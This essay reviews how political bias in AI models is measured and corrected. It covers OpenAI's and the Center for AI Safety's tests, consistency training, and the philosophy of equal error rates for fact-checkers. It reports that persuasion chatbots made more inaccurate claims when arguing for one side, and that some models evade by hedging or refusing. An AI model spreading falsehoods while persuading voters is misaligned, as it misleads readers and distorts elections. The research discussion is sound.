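OpenAI's test, from October 2025, grades replies one at a time. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 scores each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for refusals, one-sided coverage, personal political opinions, and language that dismisses or amplifies the user's viewpoint.

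The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Bias appeared mainly in replies to charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts affected the models more than strongly conservative ones. In a sample of real conversations, fewer than 0.01% of replies showed signs of political bias, partly because few conversations were about politics.

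Two of the definitions allow for unequal evidence. A reply counts as dismissive only if it goes beyond factual disagreement, so a model can tell a user that a figure is wrong without losing marks. One-sided coverage, which OpenAI calls "asymmetric coverage", counts as bias only on matters with several legitimate viewpoints, so the model can give one answer if the evidence settles a question.

This handles unequal evidence better than a requirement for equally strong cases, but somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Most people would accept a flat correction of a claim that is 99% likely to be false. If a claim is 75% likely to be false, the minority view might deserve a paragraph, though not equal space. OpenAI's published definition gives no cut-off, so the decision depends on the grader and the instructions OpenAI gave it.

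None of the five categories directly penalises a false statement. A reply that gave a wrong unemployment figure in neutral language and described both parties' policies fairly could score very well. OpenAI also excluded web search from the test, although a model's choice of sources can affect its accuracy and balance.

### Symmetry and helpfulness

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, designed a test for subtler bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs 50 subjects associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights and veganism with the carnivore diet. The model has to describe, support or argue the view that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. With five phrasings of each request, that makes 1,000 pairs.

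For the first measure, *Sentiment Consistency*, a grading model reads both replies in a pair and scores how differently they treat the two subjects. It uses a list of 38 techniques, including loaded words, selective quotation and hedging only the facts that hurt one side. For the second measure, *Helpfulness Consistency*, the grader rates each reply on its own as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the scores are averaged.

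Despite its name, the second measure doesn't directly check consistency. On an evenly spaced scale, a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would average 50%, the same as a model that partly helped both. The first measure might detect this difference.

The Center needed two measures because a model can pass a symmetry test without giving either user much help, by answering every request with caveats and declining to commit itself. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any commercial model tested, at 48.6%, and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency, at 24.4%. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

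The next table gives the Center's results for models available in May 2026, including its own run of Anthropic's test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Qwen3-14B is a small open model that the researchers also retrained.

| | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
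| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after retraining | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly even-handed in the last column and badly biased in the first, so a developer and a critic could each quote the result that suits them. The tests use different requests and standards. Anthropic warns that the more features a test compares, the less likely any model is to pass.

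Accuracy is as much of a problem here as in Anthropic's test. The list of techniques includes false balance, defined as giving equal weight to unequal arguments, and "asymmetric skepticism", which means scrutinising one side's claims while accepting the other's at face value. Suppose research supports one of the two diets much better than the other. An accurate reply in favour of the less supported diet would need more caveats, and a grader comparing the two replies might score this as asymmetric scepticism. Adding the same caveats to both replies would create false balance. Scoring such a pair correctly requires knowledge of the research on both diets, and the test doesn't check whether the grader has it.

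### Training a model towards the midpoint

The Center's training method, Political Consistency Training, rewards a model for doing well on both measures. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The researchers started with about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept roughly 500 that divide left and right. They made two sets of 500 prompts from these topics. Prompts in the first set ask how good or bad a position or person on one side is, and more helpful answers score higher. The model loses 4 points for a refusal and gains 2 for the most helpful answer.

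The second set asks the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers in advance, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. These *anchors* mark the ends of a scale from 1 to 5. During training, Gemini places each new answer on the scale and also rates its helpfulness. The model's reward is its balance score multiplied by its helpfulness score.

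| | At either anchor (1 or 5) | Between an anchor and the midpoint (2 or 4) | At the midpoint (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Answer that sits on the fence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Broken answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores discourages evasion. A helpful answer with a slight slant scores 6, while a perfectly balanced one that avoids the question scores 4.

Training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The model also stopped refusing requests in Anthropic's test. The researchers graded these results with GPT-5.5 to avoid relying on the model that had supplied the rewards. With three other graders, Sentiment Consistency after training ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, and the retrained model still came first on the average of the two measures.

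None of the reported tests measures whether the answers' accuracy changed. That matters because the method defines balance by the anchors, and one anchor may be less accurate than the other.

Suppose an audit found that a city's free buses cost $10 million a year. The Side A anchor gives that figure, while the Side B anchor gives $30 million. An answer that gives the audited figure and rejects the other may look closer to Side A's anchor, so the grader scores it 2 and it earns 6. An answer that says "estimates range from $10 million to $30 million" may look balanced and earn 12. Training therefore favours the accurate answer here only if the grader recognises the second answer as fence-sitting, which reduces that answer's reward to 4.

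The Center replies that the method affects only the gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. This is right when both anchors contain the same facts. If both gave the $10 million figure but one stressed the cost and the other the extra passengers, a balanced answer would keep the figure and mention both points. Since the anchors are supposed to sound neutral and hide their slant, many pairs probably differ only in emphasis. But when the anchors give conflicting accounts of a fact, that fact is part of the gap the method is meant to close.

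The researchers acknowledge that if the anchors are systematically uneven, the trained model will learn to treat that unevenness as balance. They checked the anchors before choosing Gemini to write them. In 97.6% of its pairs, the left and right versions differed enough to be useful, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5, which often wrote two nearly identical answers. The researchers also checked for anchors in which the model refused to take the assigned side or slanted the opposite way, but they did not check for factual errors. They have not tested anchors written by people.

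The retrained model's policy preferences also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis that places a simulated Joe Biden at −9.4 and a simulated Donald Trump at +9.7. The researchers point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate and recommend policies. That might be a better target for questions about values, but the answer to a factual question, such as what the buses cost, doesn't depend on an assembly's views.

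### Less accurate arguments for one side

There is some reason to suspect that models write less accurate arguments for one side than for the other. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in December 2025, describes experiments on whether chatbots could change votes. In the first, 2,306 Americans each discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations shifted preferences by about 2 or 3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people according to Scientific American, and one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

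An AI model with web access, made by Perplexity, then scored the chatbots' messages for accuracy, from 0 to 100. Most messages scored well, but in all three countries the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for the right-leaning candidate.

| | Less accurate side | Gap in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 22.5 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | about 2 points |
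| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | about 6 points |
| Massachusetts ballot proposal | Neither | about 1 point, not significant |

The figures for Canada and Poland come from conversations where the chatbots had the standard instructions. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbots not to use facts, the gap grew to about 7 points.

The researchers instructed the candidates' chatbots to be "fact-based", among other things. This was weaker than the order to be truthful that some accounts say the chatbots ignored. The researchers had originally written that the models were told to be accurate, but changed the wording during peer review, according to the journal's review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The only chatbot explicitly told to avoid false statements was the one that argued in a control group that cats are better than dogs.

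The gap doesn't directly measure false alarms or misses, because the chatbots weren't giving verdicts. But it shows that a model can be equally willing to argue for both sides and still serve one side worse. A Trump supporter who copied the chatbot's arguments would have had less reliable material than a Harris supporter who did the same. In this case, more accurate arguments would also have made the help more equal.

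### Explanations for the accuracy gap

The fact-checking model may have been harsher on one side. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had rated. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average rating, while the professionals' ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. That is good evidence that the model can recognise unreliable articles. But it could match the professionals well overall and still score every argument for Trump a few points too low.

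The researchers therefore showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, together with the model's assessments, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the raters agreed with each of the 80 assessments, though only slightly in the closest case. This is reassuring, but the raters saw the model's score and reasons before giving their opinion, which may have influenced them. Asking them to score the statements first would have been a stronger test.

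The scores also mix accuracy with one-sidedness. The model gave 20 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's support for school choice, partly because the passage left out criticisms of the policy. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, on the grounds that the passage was subjective and heavily biased. Any good campaign speech is one-sided, so a low score doesn't always mean that a passage contained a false statement. Suppose the model took off 20 points for one-sidedness in all of the pro-Trump passages but only half of the pro-Harris ones. That alone would produce a 10-point gap between the average scores.

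A referee also asked whether praise for a president's handling of COVID-19 is a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check. The researchers replied that claims about a candidate's character rested on factual claims that were inaccurate, "or at least could be interpreted as such". In their example, a chatbot credited Trump's tax reforms with substantial economic growth, and the checker marked this down because much of the growth continued a trend that began under Barack Obama. The objection is reasonable, but economists can disagree about how much credit a president deserves.

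Bias in the checker may explain some of the American gap, but it would have to be large to explain all of it. The lack of a gap in Massachusetts doesn't rule out such bias, because psychedelic drugs don't divide the parties as a presidential election does.

The gap may instead come from what the models learned. Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the study, suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know". AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, sees a parallel with the finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. If a model learned pro-Trump arguments mostly from posts like these, it could repeat their errors even when better arguments were available. When the researchers gave twelve other models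 opening prompts from 400 of the conversations, the pro-Trump replies also scored lower, by about 49 points on average. But the researchers didn't trace any false claim to training data, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

The small gaps in Canada and Poland suggest that the American result has more to do with Trump, Harris or the coverage of their campaign than with conservatism in general. A model trained on a different election could have a much smaller gap, or one in the other direction.

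Alternatively, the pro-Trump chatbot may have had fewer good facts to use. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes how a chatbot that needs many facts can run out of good ones and add weaker ones. This would fit the earlier example of a long briefing, but it doesn't fit the American conversations very well. If the pro-Trump chatbot had been running out of good facts, its accuracy should have fallen during the conversation, but it rose. The researchers' estimates imply that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth. The chatbot apparently had better facts available that it didn't use at the start.

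### Whether accuracy makes an argument less persuasive

A developer who keeps false claims out of both sides' speeches might worry that one side's will be less persuasive. The evidence on this is mixed. Vargiu and Nai describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate, and the models that included the most information were both the most convincing and the most prone to error.

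Lin and colleagues, however, found no association between how accurate a conversation was and how much it persuaded. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive. Since they didn't vary accuracy at random, they can't rule out that false claims helped in some conversations. But nothing in their results suggests that the pro-Trump chatbot would have been less persuasive without its false claims.

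Facts made the chatbot more persuasive. In Canada, conversations with the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points with the standard instructions, but by only 2.5 when the chatbot had to avoid facts. A developer who responded to the accuracy gap by making the model vague when arguing for one side would give that side much less help. Checking the facts in both speeches would be fairer.

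### What false balance does to readers

Journalists faced this problem long before chatbots. A reporter who quotes one expert on each side of a question may leave readers thinking that experts are evenly divided when nearly all of them agree.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers could correct for false balance if they had the numbers. All participants saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Even with the count, those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less than participants who saw only the count did, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

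Stating more clearly which side the evidence supports may work better. Clarke, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Including "Evidentiary Balance" in News Media Coverage of Vaccine Risk*, studied articles that covered both sides of the discredited link between vaccines and autism but also explained where the evidence lay. Their results suggest that these articles make readers more certain that vaccines are safe by making them less likely to think scientists are divided.

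These experiments used news articles, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. But they suggest that a model can't solve the problem by writing two equally long cases and adding a figure at the end. In Stray and colleagues' study, a short paragraph for each side won broad approval. That format suits questions about values, but on a factual question with lopsided evidence it could mislead even if every sentence were true.

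Presenting both sides evenly can make readers' estimates much less calibrated. Suppose a model gives some claims a 90% chance of being false, and 90% of them are false. If it presents both sides of each claim so evenly that readers take the chance to be 50%, the mean squared error of their estimates is 0.25. If it tells them 90% and they believe it, the error is 0.09. The model's internal scores are equally accurate in both cases, so testing those scores alone would not detect the readers' larger error. An evaluator would have to ask readers, after they read the answer, how likely they think the claim is to be false.

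### Truthfulness training and political lean

The examples so far have treated accuracy and political lean as properties that a developer can adjust separately. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that the two may be linked. They trained *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones, then had them score pairs of political statements, one left-wing and one right-wing. Training for truthfulness tended to make the reward models prefer the left-wing statements, and the preference was stronger in larger models.

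One possible explanation is that more of the left-wing statements were true, so a model that learned to recognise truth would prefer them. But many political statements are about values, and training on facts should not make a model prefer one value to another, so its preference on those statements must come from something else. For example, the model might have learned that true statements in the training data tend to use academic language, and then preferred whichever political statement sounded more academic. This would be a misleading shortcut, like the slogan in the previous section. Biased labels or a one-sided choice of training statements could produce the same preference.

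*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites the finding as a reason to correct political bias after a model's main training. The Center's results with Qwen3-14B suggest that this can work, since the model became more symmetrical and its policy preferences moved towards the centre. But the results don't include accuracy before and after the correction, so they can't show whether it removed a bias, made the model less willing to state politically awkward facts, or did both.

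A better test would use factual claims with reliable labels, include the same number of true and false claims from each side, and reword them to remove each side's usual language. If truthfulness training raised the scores of the left's claims whether or not they were true, it would have added a bias that developers could remove without losing accuracy. If it raised the scores of true claims and lowered those of false ones equally on both sides, any remaining lean on an ordinary sample of claims would reflect a difference in how often each side's claims are true, and removing that lean would make the model less accurate.

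## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

An imperfect checker that is calibrated for each side will usually have different error rates for the two sides, and mathematics can't settle whether that is unfair. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about criminal defendants. Applied to political claims, their arguments support using the same standard of evidence for both sides better than they support equal error rates. The case for a shared standard is weaker if a model uses the speaker's party as evidence.

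### The coins-and-rooms argument

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria, including equal error rates and equal precision, and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. In the main example, each person gets a random coin and goes into Room A or Room B at random. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

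| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False alarm rate (tails predicted as heads) | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate (heads predicted as tails) | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of coins that land tails | 31% | 48% |
| Average score of coins that land heads | 69% | 52% |

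The base rates are equal, but the predictor makes more mistakes about Room B because its coins are harder to predict. Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.
2. Reading the labels is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
3. This predictor violates every criterion on the list except calibration.

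So fairness requires none of the other ten criteria. Hedden agrees that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and influence people's lives. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates.

In a political version, an editor might file 40 fact-checks at random in two folders. If one folder happens to get the harder claims, the checker will make more mistakes on that folder without treating anyone unfairly. With thousands of claims, however, random filing would make the error rates almost equal, so a large gap between two parties needs an explanation other than chance. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, such as a hidden use of group membership, even though they are not unfair in themselves.

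Hedden argues for calibration because, without it, the same score would be different evidence about different groups. But calibration can require a predictor to use group membership when it has no better evidence, as the earlier library budget example showed. Hedden is inclined to accept this requirement, which in politics would mean judging a claim by the speaker's party.

### Replies to Hedden

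A coin's label describes that coin alone, and somebody could work it out by tossing the coin a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS relies on what similar defendants did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this difference matters morally:

1. People have a claim to be treated as individuals, and predictions based on other people's behaviour go against it.
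2. Such predictions therefore need a justification, usually that they prevent a greater harm.
3. The justification may succeed only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which might mean equal error rates.

If Viganò and colleagues are right, Hedden's example doesn't show that predictions like those of COMPAS can be fair without equal error rates. But the third step is only a possibility, and they don't claim to know which criterion, if any, would make the harm proportionate. Some philosophers also reject the first step, because judging people by their own past requires generalisations too.

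A fact-checker can often avoid this problem. Checking a politician's figure against the published budget requires no prediction about the politician or anyone similar. The objection applies when the model relies on the speaker's party, or on phrases it treats as signs of falsehood because other people used them in false claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes another reply, by Hu, who points out that an imperfect score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. The score therefore doesn't mean the same thing for everyone, although Hedden's case for calibration seems to assume it does. Multicalibration, described earlier, can reduce this problem but not remove it.

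Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether fairness requires calibration, arguing that people don't consider a lack of it unfair bias in ordinary hiring. Part of calibration may concern accuracy rather than fairness. Stewart and colleagues imagine two groups in which people given a score of 80% reoffend only 20% of the time. A fact-checker with similar errors would mislead everybody, but it wouldn't obviously favour either camp. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If fairness required only Spanning, the theorems would no longer force a choice between two kinds of fairness, although readers would still want calibrated scores.

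### What unequal errors may reveal

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime but find him liable in a civil suit. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages.

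Hellman therefore looks at how a rule balances the two kinds of error:

1. The balance between false alarms and misses reflects how bad the rule's designers consider each mistake.
2. Fairness requires the same balance for both groups.
3. If the ratio of the false alarm rate to the miss rate differs between groups, the designers may be applying a different balance to each.

The moderately skilled checker from the first section looks very unfair by this measure. On Side A, it has a 10% false alarm rate and a 40% miss rate, and on Side B these rates are reversed. Its designers seem to worry about insulting honest speakers on Side A and about missing false claims on Side B. But the checker flags claims from both sides at the same 50% threshold, so it weighs the two errors equally for both sides. Hellman accepts that the ratio can mislead in this way, because it also depends on how strong the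 evidence is across each group. So an unequal ratio is a reason to investigate.

An investigator should look for biased data, such as arrest records that reflect heavier policing, and for what Hellman calls "compounding injustice". For example, black defendants may have left school early because their schools were bad. If a risk score counts leaving early against them, the effect of one injustice becomes a reason to treat them worse again, even if the data are accurate.

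Two large parties that take turns in government would rarely have a complaint like this. An opposition party would have a strong one if the government had closed the party's newspapers and withheld official statistics. Few documents would then support the party's true claims, so a model might flag many of them as false and add to the censorship.

Equal ratios don't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose a checker has 80% precision on both sides but misses 20% of Side A's false claims and 40% of Side B's. With the base rates used so far, its false alarm rates are 5% for Side A and 10% for Side B. The ratio of false alarm rate to miss rate is one to four on both sides, but the checker is twice as likely to make each kind of mistake about Side B.

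Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve that accuracy without unreasonably harming predictions for others. If a model were less accurate about a small party that journalists neglect, this standard would require the developer to look for better evidence. It wouldn't justify making the model worse at judging larger parties.

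### Whether a speaker would be better off on the other side

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false alarm rates aren't unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. But the false alarm rate, the share of A-worthy papers that get a B, is 10% in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

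Filbert, who got one of the four, complains that he would have been safer in Section 1. Long answers that the teacher would have marked his paper in the same way there, and builds an argument on this answer:

1. A group's higher false alarm rate gives its members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. Without such a reason, they have no complaint that the higher rate makes the procedure unfair to them.
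3. If nobody has such a complaint, the unequal rates aren't enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Filbert might even be better off in the section with the higher false alarm rate. If the teacher marked Section 1 more harshly and gave 12 Bs there, three of them wrong, that section's rate would be only 15%. But Filbert would have a reason to stay in Section 2, where the marking was fairer.

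Long's first premise holds for a fact-checker that scores claims only by whether they cite a document. Claims that don't cite one get the same score on both sides, so joining Side A wouldn't help a truthful Side B speaker, but citing a document would help a lot.

If the model uses the speaker's party, a truthful Side B speaker has a reason to prefer being on Side A. In the library example, the model flagged the same words only when they came from Side B. That speaker's complaint is that the model used party as evidence, and equal false alarm rates wouldn't resolve it, because a model could equalise them and still treat speakers differently because of their party.

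Long also argues that a rule requiring equal false alarm rates would lead to bad decisions. The teacher would have to mark Section 2 more generously or Section 1 more harshly. If a government used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, the rule would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid. A fact-checker would have to flag some Side A claims while passing Side B claims that were equally likely to be false.

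False alarm rates can still matter indirectly. Long notes that each false alarm may do more harm as a community suffers more of them, or as outsiders generalise from them. If flags made people disbelieve everything Side B said, another false alarm about Side B could do more damage than one about Side A. That would justify a higher threshold for flagging Side B's claims, but the developer would need evidence of the extra damage.

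### Whom a false alarm wrongs

Loi and Heitz (2021) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that whether fairness requires equal error rates depends on who is harmed by a mistake. They call a practice unfair if it amounts to wrongful discrimination, which usually means leaving members of a socially important group worse off because they belong to it.

In the first example, Ann and Bob choose films using scores meant to give their chance of enjoying each one. Watching a film they like is worth 1 and watching one they dislike is worth −1, so they watch anything that scores above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob makes worse choices. Equal error rates might not help him. If the films men watch by mistake are ones they have a 10% chance of liking, each is worth −0.8 to them on average. If the films women watch by mistake are ones they have a 40% chance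 of liking, each is worth −0.2 on average.

Their second example is a judge who decides on parole. Here the prisoners are the ones harmed, and Loi and Heitz count only those who are kept in prison although they would not have reoffended. If this happens to the same share of harmless men and harmless women, neither group is worse off by this measure, and the judge's predictions need not be calibrated.

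A political fact-check affects both the reader and the speaker. The reader, like Ann or Bob, needs calibrated scores to decide what to believe or repeat. The speaker is more like the prisoner, because a false alarm damages the speaker's reputation. Calibration should therefore come first when a chatbot answers one reader in private, but the case for equal false alarm rates is stronger when it posts a public verdict under a politician's statement.

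Equal false alarm rates equalise the harm from undeserved flags only among true claims. If each side makes 1,000 claims, and 800 of Side A's and 600 of Side B's are true, a 10% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 80 of Side A's claims and 60 of Side B's. Side A would therefore suffer more harm when averaged over all claims.

A camp may also have a complaint as a competitor for votes, and the total number of mistakes matters to that complaint. The table compares the moderately skilled checker with one that has equal error rates.

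| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled checker: true claims flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Moderately skilled checker: false claims passed | 80 | 40 |
| Equal error rates (10% false alarms, 20% misses): true claims flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Equal error rates (10% false alarms, 20% misses): false claims passed | 40 | 80 |

The first checker's mistakes hurt Side B, but the second checker's mistakes help it, because Side B makes fewer true claims that the checker could wrongly flag and more false ones that it could miss. Equal error rates therefore don't make an electoral contest even.

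It isn't clear that anyone owes fairness to a political camp, as distinct from its members. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the harm a risk score does to minority defendants should be weighed against its benefits to the whole minority, including potential crime victims. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that often gives well-prepared men bad grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam might benefit because they would face less competition for jobs, but the exam would still treat the prepared men unfairly. Similarly, leaving Side B's readers better informed doesn't compensate a Side B politician whose true statement a fact-checker flagged.

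### Choosing a party and choosing claims

People can change their party more easily than their race, which weakens the comparison with racial discrimination. But joining a party doesn't make someone responsible for everything its members say. A model that treats a person's claims as less credible because of their party also discourages people from joining that party, which is bad in a democracy.

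Politicians choose their claims and can check a figure before using it, and a party can discipline members who don't. This is a good reason to accept unequal flag rates, because a side that makes more false claims should expect more flags. Unequal false alarm rates are harder to defend on this basis, because the speaker of a true claim has already done what the fact-checker wants.

An honest speaker also can't control what their colleagues say. Viganò et al. discuss the philosopher Moss, who holds that anyone who judges a person from statistics must consider that the person may be an exception. This duty can give way when the stakes are high, as when an emergency doctor uses group statistics to choose a treatment that might save a patient's life. A fact-checker seldom faces such an emergency, since it can look for more evidence or admit that it doesn't know.

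As a politician builds a record, a model can rely mostly on that record instead of their party's. Suppose a model gives the party's base rate the same weight as ten checked claims by the speaker. It would start by estimating a 20% chance that a claim by a new Side A politician is false, and a 40% chance for a new Side B politician. If each then made 50 claims that all proved true, the estimates would fall to about 3% and 7%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about three, but newcomers would still be judged almost entirely by their party's record.

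### Trust, power and incentives

Fairness between individuals leaves out some effects on politics as a whole, such as changes in trust. People who think a fact-checker is biased against them may ignore it. Suppose one checker catches 360 of Side B's 400 false claims but loses a quarter of its Side B readers, while another catches 320 and loses no readers. Averaged over all the original Side B readers, the first corrects 270 false claims per person and the second corrects 320, so the less accurate checker would do more good.

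This argument favours equal flag rates more than equal error rates, since anyone can count flags, while error rates depend on labels that the camps may dispute. But equal flag rates force mistakes when the two sides make false claims at different rates. If Side A's supporters learned that the checker had flagged their true claims to make the numbers match, they would have good reason to distrust it. A developer could instead publish one standard and the evidence behind each verdict, so both camps could check them. That might still not persuade people who only count flags.

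A better argument for equal error rates is based on the power of a widely used chatbot. Other newspapers may correct one newspaper's mistake, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to millions of people, and mistakes that mostly hurt one party could decide an election. Few people would accept a vote-counting machine that rejected 1% of valid ballots for Side A and 4% for Side B, even if rejected ballots from both sides were equally likely to be invalid.

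The comparison is imperfect because every valid ballot must count equally, while claims need not have equal influence and a party can make as many as it likes. Even in the ballot case, election officials would repair the machine or count by hand rather than make it reject more of Side A's valid ballots. The argument from power is therefore a strong reason to reduce errors and let outsiders audit them, but a weak reason to add errors on one side to match the other.

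One argument against limiting flags by side is that it weakens the incentive to avoid false claims. Suppose a checker may flag at most 30% of each side's claims and never flags a true one. If Side B makes 1,000 claims, 400 of them false, the checker can flag 300 and 100 false claims go unflagged. If Side B then makes another 200 false claims, the limit rises to 360 flags and 240 false claims go unflagged, an increase of 140. A checker with no quota and a 10% miss rate would miss only about 20 of the 200 new false claims.

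Equal error rates don't reward extra false claims in this way, because a checker that misses 20% on both sides would still catch about 160 of the new ones. But a side could manipulate its measured false alarm rate. If a checker wrongly flags 80 of Side B's 600 true claims, Side B's false alarm rate is 13%. If Side B then stops making 200 obviously true claims that the checker always passed, the rate rises to 20%, and a developer committed to equal rates would have to treat Side B more leniently.

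A single standard avoids both problems, but it creates another if the model uses party as evidence, because each member's false claims then raise the scores of other members' claims. That might encourage parties to discipline careless members. It would also let opponents harm a party by posing as its supporters and posting false claims. If the model judged each claim only on the evidence for it, it would flag those posts without making the party's honest members look less credible.

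## The options open to designers and what each costs

When one side makes more false claims, a developer can't remove every imbalance between the two sides, but can choose which to accept. The table compares seven options, some of which work well together. It uses the running example, in which 20% of Side A's claims and 40% of Side B's are false.

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up | Who bears the errors |
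|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, with unequal outcomes published | Calibration by side and the same verdict for the same score | Equal flag rates and, usually, equal error rates | Mostly Side B's truthful speakers, and readers who believe Side A's missed falsehoods |
| A different threshold for each side | Calibrated scores and roughly equal error rates | The same verdict for the same score | Truthful speakers on the side with the lower threshold |
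| Equal flag rates | A kind of balance that anyone can count | Accuracy, even if the model knows every answer | Side A's truthful speakers, and readers who believe Side B's missed falsehoods |
| Probabilities instead of verdicts | Calibration and the reader's choice of threshold | A plain answer and equal average scores | Side B's truthful speakers, whose claims get higher scores |
| Evidence without a verdict | The reader's own judgement | Clear corrections | Readers with little time or knowledge |
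| Verdicts from politically mixed raters | Protection against one camp's bias | Speed and coverage | Readers misled by claims on which the raters disagree |
| Spending on accuracy | Calibration and, as errors shrink, most kinds of balance | Money and time | The same people as before, but fewer of them |

Applying one standard to both sides, the moderately skilled checker wrongly flagged 10% of Side A's true claims and 40% of Side B's. Publishing those figures would give Side B's politicians a damaging statistic to quote, but it would also let outsiders check whether better evidence was narrowing the gap. Equal flag rates would look better in a headline, but even an all-knowing model would have to get at least 200 of the 2,000 claims wrong to achieve them.

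A model that gives probabilities doesn't need a threshold, but it still treats the two sides' true claims differently. In the earlier example, the calibrated model gave true claims an average 7.5% chance of being false on Side A and 20% on Side B. Readers also have to decide which claims to believe. Anyone who disbelieves every claim with more than a 50% chance of being false will make the same mistakes as a checker with that threshold.

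A chatbot that shows evidence without a verdict could quote the library budget and leave the reader to compare it with the politician's claim. This works well if one document settles the matter. If 30 documents conflict, the chatbot has to choose which to show, and readers may draw the wrong conclusion even from a fair selection. Koehler's participants misjudged how much experts agreed even when they had a full count of the experts' opinions.

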